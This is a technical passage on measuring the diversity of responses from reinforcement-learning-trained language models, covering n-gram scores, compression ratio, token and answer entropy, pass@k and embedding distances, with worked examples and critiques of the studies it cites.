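A researcher with several responses to each of many prompts can score each prompt's responses separately and average the scores, or pool all the responses and compute one score. Averaging measures how varied the responses to a typical prompt are. Pooling also counts wording that recurs across prompts.

Suppose sets one and two are responses to two different equations. Their separate scores are 0.40 and 1.0, which average 0.70. Together, they contain 18 different words out of 30 and 17 different bigrams out of 24, so the pooled score is 0.43. The score drops partly because "factor the quadratic then solve" appears in both sets, and pooling also doubles the amount of text.

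Li and colleagues pooled one reply to each of many messages, so their scores did not measure how much replies to the same message would vary. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* instead computes Self-BLEU over five outputs for each input, then averages over inputs. The second design is the better way to test whether a policy can give several different responses to the same problem.

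### Adjusting for expected repetition

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction for length called expectation-adjusted distinct. It replaces the total number of words with the number of *different* words to expect in a text of that length. If each of C words is an independent draw from a vocabulary of V equally likely words, the chance that a given word never appears is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C], and the adjusted score is

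EAD = U / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

where U is the number of different words observed.

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, no language satisfies the assumption that all words are equally likely. They hope the expected count under this assumption grows roughly in proportion to the true expected count, and they recommend checking on the training data that the score stays level as length changes. The score stayed level on film subtitles and Reddit posts but declined with length on Twitter.

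Human ratings also gave the correction some support. Crowdworkers rated the output of ten dialogue systems on two datasets, and the correction raised the score's Spearman correlation with their ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. But ten systems is a small sample, and the instructions told the workers to judge lexical diversity and to allow for the difficulty of adding new words to a longer sentence, which favours the adjusted score because it makes the same allowance.

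For the small sets of responses common in RLVR research, the adjustment may do very little. Liu and colleagues recommend setting V to a common figure such as 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, when comparing methods. Consider a policy that draws words evenly from a vocabulary of only 1,000:

| Total words | Different words | Unadjusted ratio | EAD with V = 30,522 | EAD with V = 1,000 |
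|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With the recommended V, the adjusted score falls almost as steeply as the unadjusted one, because 10,000 draws from 30,522 words would produce few repeats. Setting V to the policy's true vocabulary size would remove the effect of length completely if the policy used every word equally often. Real word frequencies vary widely, so even a well-chosen V will leave some effect of length. Liu and colleagues allow V to be taken from the dataset when a study concerns only one dataset, which is the better choice for mathematical solutions.

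The adjusted score can also exceed 1. Liu and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare, but *DiffSampling* (2025), a paper on token selection methods, reports values of about 1.16 throughout one of its tables. One way to get such a value is to count longer n-grams while keeping V at the number of single words. For example, 10,000 distinct bigrams would then score 1.17.

### Equal lengths and equal counts

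A more direct correction is to cut every response to the same number of tokens. This equalises the number of n-grams, so differences in total length no longer affect the score. Cutting responses can also reverse a ranking. Shaib and colleagues compared summaries by six language models, using file compression to measure repetition. At full length, StableLM's summaries of one news dataset were the most repetitive, scoring 2.72 against Llama-2's 2.54. After the researchers cut all the summaries to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 scored 2.96 and StableLM scored 2.39.

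Truncation discards everything after the cutoff. If two solutions restate the problem in the same words and then take different routes, a score based on the first hundred tokens would miss the difference. A single very short response can also force a severe cut to all the others. Shaib and colleagues point out that adding a new model with shorter output means recomputing every earlier score, which is impossible if the original texts are no longer available.

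Differences in sample count can be corrected more cleanly. If one checkpoint has 64 responses to a prompt and another has eight, a researcher can draw many random groups of eight from the 64, score each group, and average the scores. This removes the bias without discarding much information. It doesn't correct for differences in length, and a score from eight responses will still miss wording that the policy uses only occasionally.

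### Compression ratio

Shaib and colleagues recommend *compression ratio* as a fast alternative to counting n-grams. They join all the responses into one text, compress it with gzip, and divide the original size by the compressed size. Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, so a higher ratio means more repetition. In their tests, the ratio correlated strongly with most n-gram measures but only weakly with Self-BLEU, and they suggest reporting both the ratio and Self-BLEU.

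Compression ratio is much faster to compute than Self-BLEU on large datasets. Self-BLEU compares every text with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar overlap measures would take between 48 and 800 hours on a dataset of about 50,000 instructions. The difference in speed matters much less for eight or sixteen responses to one prompt. Compression ratio also doesn't require choosing a tokenizer or a maximum n-gram length, although differences in spacing and notation still affect it.

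The compression ratio still depends on length, because longer texts contain more repetition for gzip to compress. Shaib and colleagues advise reporting length beside every score because scores for texts of different lengths "are not meaningfully comparable". Gzip also finds repetition only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or several thousand words of English, so it will miss a passage that two responses share if the copies are farther apart. The result can therefore depend on the order of the responses.

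Shaib and colleagues also compress the sequence of grammatical categories, such as verb, article and noun, instead of the words. This can reveal responses that share a template but use different words. For example, "factor the quadratic then solve" and "complete the square then solve" have almost the same grammatical pattern.

### What no correction can fix

The two sets of responses to the quadratic equation have equal lengths and counts, so truncation and resampling don't change their scores. The expectation adjustment changes them by less than 0.1%, because 15 draws from a vocabulary of 30,522 words would almost never include a repeat. Set two still scores as more varied than set one, and compressing the grammatical patterns would make set one look even more repetitive.

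This is because all of these measures compare strings. Li and colleagues ran into the same limit when a technique they added to reduce overlap between replies produced variations such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which differ in wording but not in meaning. Recent work often adds other kinds of measure for this reason. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) reports Self-BLEU and the share of distinct trigrams alongside ratings by a language model and distances between numerical representations of the texts.

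## Evidence that entropy and n-gram diversity move together

Jin and colleagues (posted November 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) tested whether token entropy tracks n-gram diversity, which measures how much wording responses share. Across four training runs, the two had an average Spearman correlation of 0.88. The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The study is still good evidence that entropy tracks diversity of wording, mostly because of how the researchers set up the runs.

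### Four runs with different entropy

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. To control entropy, the researchers added a term αH to the quantity that training maximises, where H is token entropy and α is a fixed coefficient. A positive α rewards the policy for staying uncertain, and a negative α rewards it for becoming certain. They used four values:

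| α | Entropy during training |
|---|---|
| −0.001 | Collapsed more severely than in plain GRPO |
| 0 (plain GRPO) | Collapsed |
| 0.001 | Collapsed less |
| 0.002 | Rose continuously in the later stages |

At checkpoints along each run, they measured the diversity of the policy's responses to the 30 AIME 2024 problems, using n-gram diversity with N = 5 and Self-BLEU with n-grams up to length 4.

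Entropy had an average correlation of 0.8795 with n-gram diversity and 0.7879 with Self-BLEU, with the sign of Self-BLEU reversed so that higher values mean more varied wording. The Self-BLEU figure appears on a plot in the 2026 version but not in the text. An earlier version gives a Pearson correlation of 0.8692 for n-gram diversity. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so the result does not depend on using ranks.

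The n-gram diversity scores are tiny, on an axis from 0 to 0.002, because each is a product of five ratios. A score of 0.002 corresponds to a typical ratio of 0.29, and a score of 0.0005 to 0.22, so a fourfold fall in the score would mean that the typical ratio fell by about a quarter. The Spearman correlation is the same for the score and the typical ratio, because taking the fifth root doesn't change the order of the checkpoints.

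Jin and colleagues do not say how many responses per problem they used to measure diversity, or whether they scored each problem separately or pooled the responses to all 30. They used 64 responses per question for their benchmark scores, and may have used the same ones for the diversity scores. If they treated every checkpoint alike, the correlations are still meaningful, but other researchers cannot compare their own diversity scores with these. It is also unclear how much of the measured repetition is between responses to the same problem and how much is stock phrasing that recurs across problems.

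### Why wording should follow entropy

We should expect some link between entropy and shared wording. Suppose two responses to a prompt have been identical so far, and at each of the next five positions the policy splits its probability 95/5 between two tokens. The entropy at each position is 0.20 nats. The two responses choose the same token with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so they agree on all five with probability 0.905⁵ = 0.61. If training sharpens each split to 99/1, the entropy falls to 0.056 nats and the probability of agreeing on all five rises to 0.90.

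Average entropy can, in principle, fall while n-gram diversity stays high. One uncertain token near the start can lead to two responses that share little wording, but it adds almost nothing to average entropy. A policy could keep that uncertainty and lose most of its small uncertainties elsewhere. The experiment therefore tests whether entropy and diversity move together in a real model under ordinary training.

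### Two falling series always correlate

If entropy and n-gram diversity both fall at each of ten checkpoints, their Spearman correlation is exactly 1, whatever caused each decline. Jin and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so in a run where diversity fell steadily, the learning rate after any warm-up would correlate with diversity as strongly as entropy does.

A standard significance test would not catch the problem because it assumes that the ten checkpoints are independent. If they were, the two orderings would match perfectly by chance once in 10!, or about 3.6 million, cases. But successive checkpoints of one run are far from independent. Two steady trends can only move in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the chance of a coincidental match is closer to one in two.

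One remedy is to correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the levels. In this invented example, scores A and B both fall from 0.60 to 0.30:

| Checkpoint | Entropy (nats) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both scores have a Spearman correlation of 1 with entropy, but the correlation between their changes and entropy's changes is 1 for score A and 0 for score B. Score A drops most when entropy drops most, while score B drops most between checkpoints 2 and 3, when entropy barely changes.

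This remedy has two weaknesses. First, changes are noisier than levels because each one contains the sampling error of two measurements, so a real link can look weak. Second, the changes in RLVR often have a trend of their own. Entropy and accuracy both typically change fast at first and then level off, so their changes are large early and small late, which again produces a correlation even without a direct link.

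It is usually better to compare different runs at the same training step. At step 300, all the runs have had the same number of updates and the same learning rate, so neither can explain a difference between them. If the runs rank in the same order by entropy and by how varied their wording is, the shared trend is not the reason. But each run supplies only one independent observation. Four runs can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Repeating the comparison at step 350 adds little, because a run that was ahead at step 300 will probably still be ahead. Adding more runs would help much more, including repeats of the same setting with different random seeds.

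### What the four runs already answer

This second comparison is possible because the researchers chose α before training. In a single ordinary run, entropy, diversity, accuracy and the learning rate all change together, so researchers cannot separate their effects. Between runs that differ only in α, a difference in diversity at a given step must come from α or from chance.

However, the reported 0.8795 is an average of correlations computed within each run, so it does not use this advantage, and a shared trend could account for much of each correlation. Jin and colleagues plot all four runs on the same axes, so readers can compare them at the same step, but they give no coefficient for that comparison.

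The run with α = 0.002 is the most informative of the four because its entropy rose in the later stages, while the learning rate kept falling and the number of updates kept growing. Jin and colleagues report that n-gram diversity follows a similar trajectory to entropy. If diversity fell during training for reasons unrelated to entropy, it should have kept falling in this run too.

They do not give the correlation for this run separately, but the average sets a lower limit. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the lowest of the four must be at least 4 × 0.8795 − 3 = 0.52. The run with rising entropy therefore had at least a moderate positive correlation. The same calculation for Self-BLEU gives a limit of only 0.15 (assuming that 0.7879 is also an average over the four runs), so the evidence from that metric is weaker.

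The experiment shows an effect of the entropy bonus, which is slightly different from an effect of entropy. The bonus directly flattens the next-token distributions, and if it is strong enough, it can make the policy insert odd or irrelevant words, which would raise both entropy and n-gram diversity without giving a reader anything new. Entropy can also change for other reasons, such as a different clipping rule or less varied training data. Jin and colleagues show in the same paper that both of these affect entropy, but their diversity analysis covers only the four values of α. It is therefore unclear whether n-gram diversity follows entropy as closely when something other than the bonus changes entropy.

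### How far the result extends

The four runs involve one mathematics model, one algorithm and 30 competition problems. Jin and colleagues warn in the earlier version of the paper that some of their findings may not apply to other models.

There is also some reason to doubt that the link is equally strong outside mathematics. Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy while it read prompts, not while it wrote responses. Because prompts are fixed text, a fall in this entropy reflects sharper predictions rather than a change in what the model writes. After training on mathematics, it fell clearly more on AIME 2024 problems than on IF-Eval's instruction-following tasks. The diversity scores come only from mathematics, where the fall was larger.

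The analysis also does not adjust for response length, and an entropy bonus may well change it. Longer responses tend to look less varied on n-gram diversity and can do so on Self-BLEU, so their agreement does not rule out length as part of the explanation. Cutting the responses to equal length and recomputing the correlations would settle this.

Finally, both scores compare strings, so a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and n-gram diversity could occur whether a policy loses only paraphrases or whole solution methods as its entropy falls.

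### Entropy and performance

The correlations that Jin and colleagues report between entropy and benchmark scores vary widely from task to task, and they also depend on the choice of correlation coefficient. The table compares the Spearman correlations in the 2026 version with the Pearson correlations in the earlier one:

| Score | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, average accuracy | −0.89 | −0.80 |
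| LiveCodeBench, pass@64 | −0.19 | −0.72 |
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| AMC 2023, average accuracy | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| AMC 2023, pass@64 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

For average accuracy on AIME 2024, even the sign of the correlation changes between the two coefficients. A few checkpoints with unusually high entropy could be responsible, because Pearson correlation gives extreme values a lot of weight, but the two coefficients may also have been computed on different checkpoints. Either way, the result is unreliable. The strong negative correlation for LiveCodeBench is more stable, but it could easily reflect a shared trend, since the model got better at coding during training while its entropy fell.

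Comparing separate runs avoids that problem. In the earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues list final entropy and benchmark scores for 17 models they trained from the same starting point with different clipping rules, numbers of updates and methods of entropy control. Calculated from these figures, the Spearman correlation across the 17 models is 0.73 between final entropy and mean pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, and −0.03 between final entropy and average accuracy.

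The relationship between entropy and pass@64 comes mostly from the models with the lowest entropy. The four models with entropy below 0.02 nats had pass@64 scores of 67.7% to 71.3%, and the eight with entropy above 0.1 nats scored 72.0% to 75.8%. Among those eight, pass@64 did not rise consistently with entropy. The model with the best score, 75.8%, had an entropy of 0.21 nats, and the model with the highest entropy, 0.88 nats, scored 73.5%.

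This comparison of 17 methods is better evidence that very low entropy harms repeated sampling in mathematics than the correlations over training are. But the entropy values come from the last training step while the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the methods are not a random selection. A model's pass@64 can also fall because it stops solving certain problems at all, even if its solutions to the other problems stay as varied as before.

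### Keeping entropy up in other models

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) provide the main further support in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They studied larger and newer models, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and concluded that their methods maintain diversity throughout training. Their evidence for the link is indirect, however, because they measured token entropy, test scores and the ability to learn a second task, but not variety in wording, answers or methods.

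Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Besides GRPO, the methods included:

- RLOO, which updates the policy only once on each batch of responses
- DAPO, which has a looser upper clipping limit than GRPO, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster
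- ADAPO, which adjusts DAPO's upper limit during training to keep entropy near its starting level
- REPO-R, which adds to GRPO a larger reward for rare tokens in successful responses and a smaller penalty for rare tokens in failed ones, also with a target for entropy.

The table gives each method's test score and the change in entropy from the initial policy to the best checkpoint. The AppWorld scores are for the easier of its two test sets:

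| Method | AppWorld, 8B: entropy | AppWorld, 8B: score | AIME 2025, 32B: entropy | AIME 2025, 32B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | 0.46 | +40% | 0.36 |
| RLOO | +4% | 0.53 | +28% | 0.39 |
| DAPO | +40% | 0.51 | +519% | 0.31 |
| ADAPO | −2% | 0.53 | +198% | 0.34 |
| REPO-R | −9% | 0.49 | +117% | 0.35 |

On AppWorld, the method that lost most of its entropy scored lowest of the five. On AIME with the larger model, no method lost entropy, and the one whose entropy grew about sixfold scored lowest, so entropy that keeps growing is evidently not a sign of useful variety. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-3 models were already heavily optimised for AIME problems, which would leave little to discover through exploration.

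They argue that a run's whole entropy history matters more than its final value. To support this, they sum the entropy over every step up to a checkpoint and find that the total correlates positively with test accuracy. Part of that correlation arises because entropy is never negative, so the total can't fall during training, and accuracy usually rises too. Comparisons between runs are more convincing, since the methods that kept entropy steady reached higher accuracy on AppWorld.

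The retraining experiment by Petrenko and colleagues comes closest to testing diversity. They took the best 8B checkpoints from mathematics training and trained them further on AppWorld, then did the same in the opposite order. Checkpoints from GRPO learned the second task poorly. Those from DAPO, and especially REPO-R, started with ample entropy and learned it much better. These methods learn nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, so successful retraining suggests that the responses still varied in ways that affected the reward, which n-gram diversity cannot show.

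The inference is not conclusive, because a GRPO checkpoint may retrain badly for reasons other than a lack of variety. It may have specialised so much in the first task that it rarely succeeds at the second, in which case even quite varied responses would all earn the same low reward. Counting how many groups of responses contained both successes and failures at the start of retraining would help distinguish these explanations.

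The same study found a way to change entropy without adding a bonus. The training software was rounding log-probabilities to a low-precision number format before applying the clipping rule, so unlikely tokens reached the upper limit too early. Correcting this changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. With the correction and a switch to a more precise 16-bit format for training, entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing in DAPO runs of Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld. Comparing responses sampled from checkpoints trained with and without these changes would test whether n-gram diversity changes with entropy when there is no entropy bonus.

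## When token entropy and the variety of final answers diverge

Final answers are easier to compare than wording because a program can extract them and check whether they match. They also provide the clearest cases where token entropy is a misleading measure of diversity. In some models, reinforcement learning has raised token entropy while making the final answers much less varied.

### Computing answer entropy

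Answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution of final answers over repeated samples for one prompt. To estimate it, sample N responses, extract the final answer from each, and count how often each distinct answer occurs. If answer j occurs nⱼ times, its share is pⱼ = nⱼ/N, and

Answer entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose a model answers the polygon problem 32 times. If four answers occur eight times each, the entropy of the answers is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If one answer occurs 29 times and three others occur once each, the entropy is 0.41 nats. Both sets contain four distinct answers, so counting distinct answers would not distinguish them. The exponential of the entropy, called the *effective number*, is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. It is 4.0 for the first set and 1.5 for the second.

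Equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 should count as one, or differences in notation will inflate the answer entropy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) used a checker that merges mathematically equivalent answers.

Some responses contain no final answer, often because they reach the length limit. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) labels incomplete responses "NA" and counts NA as one more answer. Under this rule, a policy that answers 35 in half its responses and reaches the length limit in the other half has an answer entropy of 0.69 nats, even though 35 is the only answer it gives. Dropping the incomplete responses would give an entropy of zero, but it would leave fewer responses to estimate from when a checkpoint often fails to finish. Reporting the share of missing answers helps under either rule.

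With 32 samples, the estimate can't exceed ln 32 = 3.47 nats, and it tends to be too low when a model has many rare answers.

### Token entropy up, answer entropy down

Wu and colleagues compared five RLVR models with the models their developers started from. They sampled 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks, computed both entropies for each question, and averaged the results. ProRL-1.5B comes from an unusually long GRPO run with several measures to prevent entropy collapse, and DAPO-32B from training Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, before and after RLVR:

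| RLVR model | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1,426 → 4,989 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% | 7,745 → 10,096 |
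| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% | 6,755 → 8,697 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on all five benchmarks. Token entropy also fell on all five for the two AceReason models and Skywork, but it rose on all five for ProRL and DAPO-32B. The typical effective number of answers still fell from 3.7 to 1.9 for ProRL and from 5.0 to 1.8 for DAPO-32B, so someone tracking only token entropy would wrongly conclude that these two models had become more varied.

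Of the two 7B models, which share a starting point, Skywork has lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). This pattern holds on all five benchmarks, but on two of them the gap in answer entropy is only 0.01 nats, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the results for ProRL and DAPO-32B.

Missing answers might explain part of the fall in ProRL's answer entropy on AIME 2024, from 2.15 to 1.24 nats. The starting model's responses averaged 16,363 tokens, against a limit of 32,768, so some probably never finished. ProRL's responses were less than half as long. If more of them reached an answer, the NA category would shrink, and answer entropy could fall without the completed answers becoming more alike. But the NA category can add at most 0.69 nats to any question's entropy, and the fall was 0.91, so some of it must come from completed answers becoming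 more alike.

### Why the two can separate

Sequence entropy splits by final answer in the same way as it does by strategy:

Sequence entropy = answer entropy + average entropy among responses with the same answer

Nearly all the variety in DAPO-32B's responses is between responses that reach the same answer. Multiplying the model's token entropy by its mean response length gives a rough sequence entropy of 1,400 nats, while its answer entropy is 0.61. Token entropy can therefore rise or fall a great deal without the answers becoming more or less varied.

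Response length could explain the divergence in ProRL. The same rough estimate, mean token entropy times response length, fell from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats because responses became 38% shorter. So the policy's full responses may have become less varied even though it was more uncertain at a typical token. Length can't explain the divergence in DAPO-32B, where this estimate rose from about 260 to 1,400 nats while the final answers became more concentrated.

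The sampling settings may also contribute. Wu and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, but computed token entropy from the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary. Some of the added entropy may come from unlikely tokens that the sampler rarely or never drew. Computing both entropies from the same distribution would show how large this effect is.

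### Evidence from matched training runs

The five models above come from different developers, who used different data and methods. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several algorithms under the same settings, then sampled 256 responses per question. After GRPO, token entropy on AIME 2025 fell from 0.134 to 0.054, but answer entropy hardly changed, going from 4.904 to 4.916. With a variant that trains only on responses with negative advantages, token entropy on AMC 2023 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.124, while answer entropy fell by about a third, from 2.563 to 1.741.

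Yao and colleagues probably report answer entropies in bits, because one value is 6.06 and the entropy of 256 samples can't exceed 5.55 nats. Comparisons within their results still hold, but the values can't safely be compared directly with those from Wu and colleagues.

Token entropy and answer variety can also rise together. Song and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that penalises repeated answers within a batch, starting both from Qwen2.5-7B. On training questions that the model had not yet solved, eight responses contained an average of 5.4 distinct answers with the penalty and 4.8 without it. Token entropy over all responses was also higher with the penalty (0.125 versus 0.095), but this difference is less certain because each method had only two seeds.

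Rewarding token entropy directly may add little variety to the final answers. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested a method that adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. They measured the *collision rate*, the share of response pairs with the same final answer, on problems that the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved at most a quarter of the time. The rate was 0.159 for the entropy method and 0.166 for GRPO, so the answers were about equally varied.

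Yeo and colleagues' own method gives more credit to uncertain steps in correct responses and penalizes confident steps in wrong ones more heavily. Its collision rate was much lower, at 0.101. In training runs on a related model, Qwen3-4B, their method ended with lower token entropy than the entropy method, which had the highest of all. This suggests that higher token entropy does not bring more varied answers, but the collision rates and token entropies come from different starting models.

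### When concentration is harmful

When a question has one correct answer, the ideal policy always gives it and has an answer entropy of zero. A change from 8/8/8/8 to 29/1/1/1 is an improvement if the 29 responses are correct, but the entropy is the same 0.41 nats if all 29 give the wrong answer of 70 diagonals for the polygon.

A rise in answer entropy can be equally ambiguous. Wu and colleagues describe a policy that gives the correct answer 10% of the time and a single wrong answer otherwise, so its answer entropy is 0.33 nats. If training makes the two answers equally likely, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats, and if further training makes the correct answer 90% likely, the entropy falls back to 0.33. The policy improves at both steps, so answer entropy needs to be interpreted alongside accuracy.

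It is also possible to separate the two. If a is the share of correct responses, then

Answer entropy = H_b(a) + (1 − a) × entropy among the wrong answers

where H_b(a), the entropy of a two-way split between a and 1 − a, depends only on accuracy. The entropy among the wrong answers shows whether a model's mistakes are varied or whether it keeps making the same one.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, grouped questions by difficulty to look for harmful concentration. They sampled 256 responses per question from two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model never or almost never solved.

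On the hardest questions, the fall must come mainly from responses concentrating on fewer wrong answers, rather than shifting to the right one. Among training questions that the 1.5B base model failed in all 256 attempts, the average success rate after RLVR was only 0.5%, so nearly all the responses were still wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't measure token entropy, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have revealed this.

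They also report that some hard questions became harder after training. The 1.5B base model solved 18 test questions only one to four times in 256 attempts each, and the trained model never solved three of those 18. This is weak evidence, because the base model would probably also miss a few of them in another 256 attempts.

A plausible reason for concentration on wrong answers is that updates from easier questions change the shared parameters and can sharpen the policy on hard questions too. If 1% of the responses to a hard question are correct, a group of eight contains no correct response 92% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing to the update. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this sharpening helps where the most common answer is right and hurts where correct answers are rare.

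Song and colleagues found a similar spillover. They compared the responses generated over a whole GRPO run with an equal number from the base model. The GRPO run produced fewer distinct answers, even on questions it had not yet answered correctly.

### Pass@k measures coverage

With independent samples, pass@k depends only on each question's chance of a correct response. It therefore ignores variety among correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) points out, and variety among wrong answers. Researchers still often use it to measure diversity, reasoning that a model with varied responses is more likely to get at least one right. Song and colleagues, for example, write that it shows the loss of diversity after reinforcement learning most cleanly.

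Suppose one policy answers the polygon problem with 35 half the time and 70 the other half. Another also answers 35 half the time, but spreads its mistakes evenly over 16 wrong answers. Their answer entropies are 0.69 and 2.08 nats, but their pass@k is the same for every k.

At large k, pass@k mainly measures *coverage*, the share of questions on which the model has at least a small chance of success, so it can miss a loss of diversity. In Kim and colleagues' results, RLVR raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2% and left pass@256 almost unchanged (97.2% before, 97.0% after), but answer entropy fell at every difficulty level.

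Coverage can also come from guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. They suggest also reporting the share of problems on which a model's success rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as 20% or 80%. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, with more weight on thresholds near zero as k grows.

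An overall pass@k score also hides which questions a model has gained or lost. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models question by question, counting a question as solved if at least one response passed the checker. They drew between 1,024 and 8,192 responses per question, depending on the model and benchmark. The results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a separate checkpoint from the ProRL series, were:

| Solved by | Questions |
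|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the RLVR model (gained) | 48 |
| Only the starting model (lost) | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some questions would move between these groups by chance, because a model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts may fail every time in the next set. But if the two models had the same success rates, gains and losses would be about equally common. The split of 175 losses to 48 gains is far too uneven for chance to explain the net loss of coverage.

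The model may still be able to solve a "lost" question, since zero successes in 8,192 attempts means only that the success rate is below 0.037%, with 95% confidence. The counts also don't show what happened to the variety of answers, because a question counts as lost whether the trained model repeats one wrong answer or gives dozens of different ones.

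## Measuring differences in meaning

N-gram measures gave a higher diversity score to three paraphrases of one method than to three responses that used two methods. To avoid this mistake, researchers compare what responses mean, using three main tools: distances between embeddings, entropy over groups of responses that imply one another, and judges that decide whether two responses are equivalent. All three rely on a second model, whose errors affect the measurement.

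### Wording measures and human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures on sets of responses whose diversity they controlled. In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, varying the content as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times, varying the wording but keeping the meaning. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

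Both tests covered story endings, replies to Reddit comments, and completions of three-word prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations for the three tasks in that order:

| Measure | With temperature | With content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (average of lengths 1 to 5) | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
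| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

The n-gram measure correlated most strongly with temperature and least strongly with content diversity. Half the response sets had high content diversity and half had low, so even a measure that separated the two groups perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.87, unless many of its scores were tied. Human ratings of story endings came close to that limit.

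People who rephrase a sentence tend to reuse some of its words, which may partly explain why the n-gram measure did well on content. Tevet and Berant therefore selected 3,000 sets of responses in which the measure had zero correlation with content. For the Reddit replies in this subset, human ratings still had a correlation of 0.7 with content, and Sentence-BERT had 0.6. The tests did not include Self-BLEU, but a similar measure that compares n-gram counts between pairs of responses had correlations with content of 0.33 to 0.56, no better than distinct n-grams.

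Those responses were single sentences. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking on longer texts from newer models. Three annotators compared models in pairs on 50 problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. The researchers measured each metric's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for embedding similarity, 0.37 for distinct-1 and 0.35 for Self-BLEU. With only 150 comparisons, the gap between the first two could easily be chance, and sampling the solutions another way lowered semantic entropy's kappa to 0.48.

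Wording and meaning often vary together. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, measured semantic, lexical and grammatical diversity in 100,000 stories from four models, using five sampling settings. A single combination of the three measures, with almost equal weights, accounted for 85.8% of their variation. This is compatible with the results of Tevet and Berant, whose workers deliberately varied wording while holding meaning fixed. A change of model or sampling setting can shift every kind of diversity at once, and a lexical measure may then be an adequate proxy for diversity of meaning, but reinforcement learning does not necessarily shift them together.

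### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For n responses with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the average pairwise distance is

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

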